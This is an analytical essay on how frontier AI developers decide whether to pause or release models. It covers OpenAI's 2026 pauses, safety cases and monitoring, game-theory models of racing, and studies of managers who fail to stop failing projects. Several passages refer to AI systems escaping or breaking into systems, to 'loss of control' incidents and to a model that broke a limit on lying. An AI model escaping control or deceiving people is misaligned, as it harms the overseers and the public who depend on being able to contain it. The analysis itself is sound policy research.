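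OpenAI wants to base its decisions on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

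Six weeks later, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the company said that every research job involving AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Either OpenAI had made very quick progress or it was using "safety case" for something less rigorous than the September post described. If staff can attach one general document to hundreds of jobs, the requirement will soon become a formality. It would mean more if approvers sometimes rejected a case.

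Executives can't avoid the expense of monitoring so easily. Constantin described the roughly 20% overhead as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high if it means all of OpenAI's computing, because the estimate covers only monitored work. But monitoring has expanded, and by the autumn it covered all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as employees' use of Codex. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, a trivial amount for a company of its size. Monitoring is a more demanding commitment because leaders have to keep paying for it in months when nothing goes wrong.

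### Calls to slow down

While OpenAI was changing its own practice, leaders across the industry began calling for a general slowdown. On 31 August, Anthropic called for companies to coordinate on safety and on how fast they develop more capable models. Three days later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki said that OpenAI had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it was not confident enough about safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Altman then endorsed a call by Anthropic executives for developers to slow down, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Rai writes that Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in the call.

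Some people suspected a commercial motive. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* pointed readers to an accusation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were slowing progress, possibly to control the market. The leading developers would gain from rules that held back companies close behind them. Their warnings could still be true, but this potential gain is a good reason to look at what they did next.

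OpenAI acted on its statements with the September halt and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, so delaying it can delay later models too. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It is less clear what Google and SpaceXAI have changed.

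OpenAI says that it paused even though this hurt its competitive position and it didn't know whether other developers applied similar standards. Around the start of December Amodei proposed laws on the pace of frontier development. Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on models' abilities, which a company could exceed only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They left open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base them partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare between companies. This is a serious weakness, because a developer that can't check a rival's score has little reason to trust that the rival has stopped.

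Altman's other September promise was easier for OpenAI to keep on its own. On 12 September, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, he said that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to the company. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, but the agreements fell short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Boise State Public Radio reported these details in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

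OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements let OpenAI remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. He welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise, which seems a fair reading of the terms.

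### Why the leaders changed course

The July break-in is the most obvious reason for the first pause. OpenAI stopped its riskiest research immediately afterwards, although it denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the break-in. The finding about Astra then gave the company a separate reason to keep some work on hold.

Pressure from staff was not enough by itself, since employees had asked for better monitoring for months. It may have carried more weight after July. Executives had dismissed a warning that proved accurate, so they had good reason to listen when researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra. They could also expect that if they ignored more warnings, those emails would reach a newspaper too.

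The effect of the break-in is hard to separate from that of the publicity it brought, but a less famous episode helps a little. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, OpenAI said it had paused access to another internal model after limited use revealed failures that its tests had missed. It had since used those failures to design new tests, so the pause probably came before most of the publicity. OpenAI was therefore able to stop using a model without a scandal, at least when few people were using it.

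Legal pressure grew later. Alabama opened an investigation into the break-in in late August, when the first pauses were already under way. California sued on 16 November, after both training halts and seven weeks after OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so the suit can't have caused those decisions, though OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected something like it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A trial could bring out much better evidence of what executives knew and when.

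OpenAI's plans to raise money could have made its leaders more cautious or more hasty. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company has postponed a public listing until next year and is seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors would dislike another accident, which is a reason to hold back a faulty model, but their desire for growth is also a reason to replace it quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, but that timing could easily be a coincidence.

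Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need for its own pause in August, so restraint by rivals can't explain OpenAI's pause that month. Such restraint more plausibly influenced the decision in late September, when Anthropic had publicly called for everyone to slow down and OpenAI could hope to fall less far behind by waiting.

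By then the same executives were dealing with a second escape, a state investigation, worried staff and constant press coverage. A single decision can't show which of these pressures changed their minds, or whether they would have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without them.

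## Formal models of competition and safety effort

A formal model can isolate the effect of competition on executives by leaving out the other pressures on them. Researchers using game theory write down what each developer gains from each choice, assume that it picks the better one, and work out the result. Their simplest tool is a table of payoffs.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release similar models. Each can run all its safety tests or cut them short to launch sooner, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and the chance of an accident. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

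| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts testing** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test for safety or cut testing. If B tests, A gets 4 by cutting and 3 by testing. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 0 by testing. A therefore gains 1 by cutting whatever B does, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both cut and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both tested.

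Now suppose that cutting alone pays only 2, perhaps because some customers avoid a developer that skipped its tests.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts testing** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by testing if B tests, and by cutting if B cuts. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on what each developer expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should test if it thinks B is more likely than not to test. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

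A promise by developer A to test changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because developer B does better by cutting even if it believes A. In the stag hunt the promise can help, since B will test if it believes A. But B has some reason to doubt the promise. Even if A plans to cut, it gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1 when B tests, so it would make the same promise.

Verification removes that doubt. If an outside tester can show B that A has committed to full testing, B will test too in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same proof hurts A, because B can cut testing knowing that A won't, and get 4 while A gets 0.

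A fine of 2 for cutting would lead both developers to test in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reduces the payoff from cutting alone to 2 and the payoff when both cut to -1, so each developer does better by testing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, it removes the outcome where both cut, leaving only the one where both test. Any fine above 1 would be enough, provided the developer expects to pay it. If a regulator catches only half of those who cut, a fine of 2 costs 1 on average, which just cancels the gain from cutting. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation looks too small to deter cutting by itself.

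### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can choose how careful to be, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a random skill level *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

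Building a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, the teams have nearly equal skill, and the team that cuts the most precautions is likely to win.

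If *e* = 1 and µ = 1, two teams that know neither their own skill nor their rival's will both settle at *s* = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. When both have chosen the same *s* and one lowers it by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. The two effects balance at *s* = ½.

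Putting other values into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

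More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win in a larger field, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and they are less likely to win against many rivals.

Less hostile teams take fewer risks because losing bothers them less. The zeros in the table are cases where a team never gains by cutting precautions, and are not forecasts.

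More surprisingly, information about skill can increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak will probably lose unless it takes more risk. When every team's skill is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. With *e* = 1, its safety level equals its lead, because any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake it by taking bigger risks. A leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore accepts a 90% chance of disaster. This fits with Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it has a clear lead, since that is when caution is least likely to let a rival overtake it. The result also suggests that published test scores could make a close race more dangerous by showing rivals how close they are.

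Some experimental evidence supports the idea that teams take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were losing, and also responded to their opponent's last move. Under the rules given in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moved a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe choice raised the company's risk of losing everything at the end. That loss fell only on the company that took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a disaster they shared with their rivals.

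### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out what would have to change for developers to be careful together. All three were at OpenAI at the time. They started from a general version of the payoff table, in which a developer thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*. It should cooperate if

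*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cuts corners alone, and *d* if both cut corners. This gives five conditions that favour cooperation:

- **High trust:** each developer thinks the other is likely to cooperate (*p* is high).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both cooperate (*a* is high).
- **Low exposure:** a developer that cooperates alone doesn't lose much (*b* is not too low).
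- **Low advantage:** a developer that cuts corners alone doesn't gain much (*c* is low).
- **Shared downside:** both suffer if both cut corners (*d* is low).

The two payoff tables above differ only in *c*, which falls from 4 to 2. When *c* is 4, trust is not enough, because a developer gains by cutting even if it is certain its rival will test. When *c* is 2, the outcome depends on whether the developers trust each other to test.

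Suppose the risk of catastrophe in the prisoner's dilemma is so high that both developers get -2 instead of 1 if both cut. A developer that expects its rival to cut will now test, since 0 is better than -2, but one that expects its rival to test will still cut and collect 4. Each developer would like to be the only one that cuts, so trusting a rival to test becomes a reason to cut. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that trust can backfire in games like this. This is a troubling exception to the expectation that greater danger brings rivals together.

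Safety rules, lawsuits and customers can all change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues thought this was why drug companies, which also gain from launching early, don't generally compete by neglecting safety. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many victims of an accident would not be customers, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

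Cooperation is also easier when the same companies interact repeatedly, because they can punish each other for cheating. If AI progress became fast enough, though, there might be no later round in which to retaliate.

### When customers pay for safety

In the racing model, safety only slows a team down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes nearly the opposite. In its setup, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer model is therefore worth more to the agency, and the developer can charge more for it.

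The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates its fees with the agencies, which may do extra safety training before competing for customers. Tsoy found that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The developer may still spend too little, because part of the benefit of a safer model goes to agencies and their customers. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, but a very strict one cuts profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

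Tsoy deliberately left out catastrophes, which limits what the result implies for dangerous-capability tests. An agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a virus. According to Dario Amodei, some of Anthropic's rivals advertise their looser limits on biology. Customers may therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt for everyday reliability but not for the most severe risks.

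### Promises that depend on the rival

A developer can avoid being the only one testing for safety by promising to test only if its rival does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) credits the theory of such promises to Tennenholtz in 2004 and Kalai and colleagues in 2010. In this theory, each player submits a computer program to choose its action, and the program can read the other player's program first.

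Suppose each developer in the prisoner's dilemma submits a program that chooses safety testing if the other program is identical to it, and cuts testing otherwise. Both developers then test, and each gets a payoff of 3. A developer that submits any other program faces a rival that cuts testing, so it gets at most 1. Neither developer has a reason to switch, even though cutting testing would be the better choice in the ordinary game.

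Companies can't read each other's intentions the way programs can read each other's code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing strategies this way may be impractical even for software agents. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similarly conditional, but Anthropic itself judges whether those competitors have been careful.

A shared auditor might be a workable substitute. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a proposal in which every developer signs a separate agreement with the same outside tester. Each agrees to pause certain work if its own model or another developer's model fails the tests, so no developer would have to stop while its rivals carried on. The scheme could conflict with antitrust law, because a court might see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output. A law requiring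 the pause would remove this problem.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied whether two companies could restrain each other without an auditor. Each company continuously chooses how fast to develop its models, from a stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own fixed rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profit grows as its own models improve and shrinks as its rival's improve.

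If the risk is low, both companies earn more when both race than when both slow down, so they have no reason to agree on restraint. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, much as in the stag hunt. At high risk, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing is no longer stable.

In one example of intermediate risk, a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of its expected profit, but that is enough to make it race. If it expects the rival to catch up and then slow down too, slowing down has the higher expected profit.

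The companies can hold each other to a safe pace by threatening to race forever if either one exceeds it. This works best when each can quickly see what the other is doing. If a company can keep a new AI system secret for months, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and at intermediate risk a long enough delay makes the agreement collapse. In this model, lengthy internal testing can therefore undermine the agreement unless the developer tells its rival what it has.

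This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond repeatedly, so the same knowledge helps them catch a rival that cheats. Real developers seem closer to the second situation, since they release several models a year and watch each other closely.

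### What one careful company achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the race among three identical developers in the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, developers who race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%.

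Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that racing developers would go that fast, so neither figure is a finding. The comparisons between policies are more useful, although they also depend on the scenario. When one developer adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly, so the industry benefits much less than it would from a rule for everyone. Making every developer use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times the starting level, reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because they still race.

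Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limits or penalties. In the model, audits could reduce the risk by encouraging more safety work, but they would not slow the race because each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

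### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people in the industry describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to help build the means to slow development. The signers said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

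Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic rejected this description a year earlier in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player would prefer that all of them slowed down, but Karnofsky thinks too many people in AI don't want that, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them. If Anthropic stopped, he expects its rivals would say "This is awesome!" and find it easier to recruit people who want to win. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

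His objection matters because it changes which remedies would work. A developer that sees little danger and considers most testing a waste of time might get 4 from cutting alone, 3 if both cut, 1 if both test and 0 from testing alone. It gains 3 by cutting whatever its rival does, so a fine of 2 no longer stops it. It would also refuse a conditional promise, since it prefers everyone cutting to everyone testing. With verification, the careful developer would only learn that it was falling behind.

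Karnofsky's view implies that Anthropic is right to keep competing. His personal stake in the company is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make him wrong about rivals. The July statement is better evidence against him, because in it senior people at several of those rivals say they want the means to slow down together. But its signers don't necessarily decide what their companies do. Even a developer that planned to race would like others to slow down, so it could publicly support restraint without changing its plans. OpenAI's pauses that year are more convincing because they delayed its own work. Karnofsky acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation could change.

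*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma model, arguing that racing is often against a player's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, some developers are racing because they have misjudged their payoffs, and better evidence about the danger might change their behaviour without a fine or a treaty.

The two sides disagree less about what governments should do. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Karnofsky also sees no way to make the risk really low unless government policy holds everyone to the same rules. They still disagree about whether verification would be enough. It could be enough if developers want to stop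 together and only distrust each other, but a developer that doesn't want to stop would have to be forced.

Fines might not be large enough to force developers to put effort into safety. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years, and developers will be under pressure to earn a return on it. Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei has proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails strict safety standards. If regulators could enforce it, a ban on release would work even against a developer that stood to gain enormously from launching, because the developer could not simply pay a fine and launch anyway.

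### What the models leave out

All these models treat a company as a single decision-maker with clear goals. OpenAI did not behave like one in 2026, when employees asked for better monitoring and executives put the schedule first. A payoff table can't show whether a warning reaches the person who decides, or whether that person cares about a fine on the company. Askell and colleagues also point out that a company may neglect safety without choosing to, because it fails to foresee the consequences.

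In the models, testing also directly makes a product safer. In practice, a safety evaluation provides information, which reduces risk only if leaders act on it. A developer that ran every test, interpreted the doubtful results in its own favour and launched on time would still count in the payoff tables as one that "tests fully".

Researchers make different assumptions in these models about whether safety work slows a company down. The computing power that OpenAI uses for monitoring suggests that it can. But a serious accident can also slow a company down, as the July break-in did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that companies which invest heavily in reducing risk "may" be at a competitive disadvantage, and that evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term is limited.

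Nobody has measured the payoffs either. The ranking of the payoffs is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, but a regulator setting a fine needs to know how much a developer gains by cutting safety effort. Companies have some of the relevant data. OpenAI, for example, presumably knows how its sales changed between withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing its replacement.

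## Go/no-go models and experiments on managers who should stop

Game theory can treat a company as a single player, but someone inside it has to look at the test results and decide whether to go ahead. Manufacturers have long used gates to organise such decisions. Researchers in management and marketing have run experiments on what managers do when the evidence favours stopping.

### How a gate works

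The best-known system is the stage-gate model of Robert Cooper, who studies how companies develop new products. *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) describes Cooper's 1990 version, in which a project goes through five stages: a quick assessment, a detailed investigation that produces a business case, development, testing, and finally full production and launch. Managers must approve the project at a gate before each stage. Each stage usually costs more than the one before, so a company saves the most by stopping a bad project early.

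Stage-Gate, the company that markets the method, gives every gate the same structure. The project team summarizes what it learned in the last stage. Named managers, the gatekeepers, judge the project against criteria that apply to all new products at their company, then choose one of four outcomes. "Go" releases the resources for the next stage, "kill" ends the project, "hold" suspends it, and "recycle" sends it back to the team to redo some of the work.

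Gatekeepers need to agree on the criteria before there are results, because a team that has worked on something for a year can nearly always find a measure on which it looks good. If the gatekeepers later want to change the criteria, they at least have to explain why.

Stage-Gate's own criteria would do little for safety, though. They cover strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's existing strengths, and financial reward against risk. Harm to outsiders counts only if it threatens the company's finances. Frontier developers therefore have to add criteria such as capability thresholds. In other respects, their release process already resembles a gate, with test reports as the deliverables and the chief executive as the main gatekeeper. OpenAI made a no-go decision when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

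The evidence that gates improve decisions is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, Cooper and Edgett (2012) studied 211 businesses and reported that most firms used some process of this kind. Cooper and Edgett regretted the lack of hard evidence on how to govern it, and they had no reason to understate the evidence because they promote the method themselves.

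Gates can also fail in a predictable way. In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) examined how the former mobile phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources to its projects. At the early gates, projects were too uncertain for anyone to show that a business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing the project and less interested in updating the case. Revising a case downwards drew more of the organisation's attention to the project, which seemed to make stopping it less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern in data from a second company.

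A frontier developer could easily follow the same path. Early in training, its staff don't know what the model will be able to do. By the time they have reliable test results, the company has spent most of the money and may have planned a launch.

### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. An example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on who bears the harm.

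Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it gains 4 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not, and withholding it gains 0. Releasing it without a test gains 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 100 = 1.92 on average, so a developer with no test available should release it.

Now add a test that catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

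| | Clear result | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 980 safe models | 882 | 98 |
| 20 unsafe models | 4 | 16 |

If the developer releases only the models with a clear result, it gains 4 on each of 882 models and loses 100 on each of four. That averages about 3.13 per model, including the ones it doesn't release. The test is therefore worth about 1.21 per model (3.13 minus 1.92). The developer should run it as long as the delay and staff time cost less than that, which is about 30% of the gain from releasing a safe model.

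Most warnings are false alarms, since 98 of the 114 flagged models are safe. The developer should still heed them, because a flagged model has a 14% chance of being unsafe and releasing it loses 10.6 on average.

This changes if the company bears only a tenth of the harm, so that an unsafe release means a loss of 10 for the company and 90 for other people. Releasing a flagged model now gains the company about 2.0 on average, so it does better by releasing the model whatever the test result, and the test is worth nothing to it. Obeying the warnings would reduce its average payoff from 3.72 to 3.49. The company might still run the test to satisfy a regulator or reassure customers, but it would have no financial reason to act on a warning.

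With these numbers, the company gains by obeying the test only if it bears at least about a quarter of the harm. Fines and lawsuits could increase its share, and a more accurate test would lower the share needed. If the test wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe models, even a company that bore a tenth of the harm would gain by obeying it, because it would give up fewer safe launches.

The decision depends on beliefs as well as incentives. An executive who bore all the harm but, before the test, put the chance of an unsafe model at 0.2% instead of 2% would also release after a warning. The break-even estimate is about 0.5%. Two honest executives could therefore see the same warning and disagree about the launch only because one was more optimistic before the test.

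### Why managers keep going

The experiments on managers mostly concern commercial failures, and they suggest that early optimism is hard to correct. Researchers call the tendency to persist with a failing choice "escalation of commitment". In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students role-play a business investment decision. He varied whether the student was responsible for an earlier investment and whether it had gone well. Students put the most new money into an earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had turned out badly.

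In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) presented senior executives with a failed product launch and asked whether to continue. Between 45% and 100% of them kept the product going, depending on the condition. All 20 academic experts who saw the financial information for that decision chose to stop.

Schmidt's experiment followed a failing project through three gates. His 285 participants came from executive MBA programmes and had worked for 7.2 years on average. Some first chose whether to develop an airbag sensor or a brake sensor, which made them responsible for the project. Everyone then got the same forecasts, which fell further short of the company's targets at each gate.

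At the first gate, 84.4% of the responsible participants voted to continue, compared with 69.4% of the others. Novelty also had an effect, with 81.7% continuing when Schmidt described the product as innovative and 72.0% when he did not. Willingness to continue then fell in every group. At the second gate, 43.3% continued with the innovative product and 29.6% with the ordinary one, and by the last gate neither responsibility nor novelty made a significant difference. The credibility of the forecasts' source made no difference at any gate.

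So people did respond to bad news, but some took longer. Stopping a product one gate late costs a manufacturer money, but a frontier developer that stops one gate late could already have passed the point at which a model can do harm.

*Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (Schmidt and Calantone) suggests that the excitement around a very new product makes managers reluctant to end it. Frontier models are very new products, so this result is discouraging for AI.

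In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) tested whether people persist because they made the first decision or because they believed in the product. Their 142 participants, about two-thirds MBA students and the rest mid-level managers, considered a $2.5 million investment in a new valve for lorries. Of these, 98 decided whether to launch it, with the prospect of a fast track to senior management if it succeeded. The other 44 gave anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision. In the scenario, they then spent two years on a different project.

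After those two years, market share was well below the forecast because of a production fault that nobody could fix. Selling the equipment would bring in more than the product was likely to earn. The researchers left out 12 people who had opposed the launch or seemed likely to have done so. Of the other 130, 68 (52%) kept the product.

Participants who had only given opinions often kept the product too. The best predictor of the decision was how promising people still thought the product was, a judgement their first impressions had distorted. Participants also changed their minds about what mattered. The analyst's report had given market share 70% of the weight in the product's success and market growth 8%. When share disappointed and growth did better than expected, participants tended to give less weight to whatever had disappointed them and more to whatever had gone well.

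A release team could do this without noticing, by deciding after a bad result that the test had never been a good guide to real danger. Sometimes the test really was a poor guide, which makes the habit hard to spot.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that people can escalate without being responsible for the first decision. The study supports this, but it doesn't show that responsibility is harmless. People who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue. When the researchers took beliefs into account, the estimated effect hardly shrank but was no longer statistically significant, which could easily happen to a real effect in a study of this size.

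### Rules set in advance and fresh deciders

Boulding and colleagues tested five ways of helping executives stop. Giving managers better information did little, as did asking them to write their own stopping rule at launch. Some ignored the rule they had written. A predetermined rule and a new person making the second decision worked best, but none of the five methods removed the bias completely.

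The weakness of self-written rules is a problem for safety frameworks, because developers write their own. xAI published a limit on lying and, a week later, released a model that broke it. A legal limit would be closer to the kind of rule that worked, but California's law mostly requires developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves.

The evidence for bringing in a new decision-maker is more mixed. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that changing the decision-maker in commercial lending reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, found that the benefit depended on how the company talked about the failure. They gave 123 employees of an engineering firm a case based on the firm's own practice. In the case, the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a customer and spent $60,000, and the customer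 now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Participants could save the remaining $40,000 or risk it on a 20% chance of recovering everything.

The researchers told half the participants that they had authorised the money themselves and half that a predecessor had. They also described the original decision as showing either good or poor judgement. The table gives the number who chose to continue, leaving out five who did not answer.

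| | Good judgement | Poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the first decision | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Took over from a predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Replacing the decision-maker made stopping much more likely when the company praised the original decision, but not when the company criticised it. Overall, replacement made almost no difference, as 50% of the responsible participants and 45% of the replacements continued. However, the participants only imagined having made the first decision, which may have weakened the effect of responsibility.

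Barton and colleagues suggest keeping the original decision-maker and presenting setbacks in a negative light. This advice could be dangerous for safety evaluation. Everyone in their experiment received accurate information, but company staff who expect blame have a reason to soften a bad test result before it reaches the chief executive.

In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that making a bad outcome less threatening was among the most effective remedies they compared, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. The two may be compatible, because telling an executive that the original plan was sound could encourage another attempt, while promising that nobody will lose their job over a cancelled launch makes it easier to give up.

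Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), two of whom had earlier recommended changing the decision maker, challenge that advice more directly in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* They presented the first decision as a real option, meaning an investment that buys the right to decide later, once a particular event has occurred. People who saw the project this way gave more weight to bad news about the event. They escalated less than newcomers did, so keeping the same person was better in this setting.

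*Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping* reports that gatekeepers who reason through a decision escalate less than those who follow their intuition. The study found this both in people's usual habits and in an experiment that randomly assigned experienced practitioners to one frame of mind or the other.

For a frontier developer, the safest reading is that a separate decision-maker is useful but can't replace a rule that somebody else has set. Under Biyalogorsky and colleagues' explanation, a board member who has heard for months how good the next model is could be as biased as the chief executive.

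### When ignoring a warning does no harm

In the worked example, 86% of the models that the test flags are safe. An executive who released three flagged models in a row would have about a 64% chance of seeing no harm, and might reasonably start to doubt the test, even though it would be no worse than before and the next flagged model would be just as likely to be dangerous.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, reports experiments on near misses, events in which luck prevented a disaster. In one experiment, people judged a manager much the same whether the manager's space mission had narrowly escaped failure or simply succeeded. In another, players guiding a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a storm was possible. Those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to take the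 risk, although the danger had not changed.

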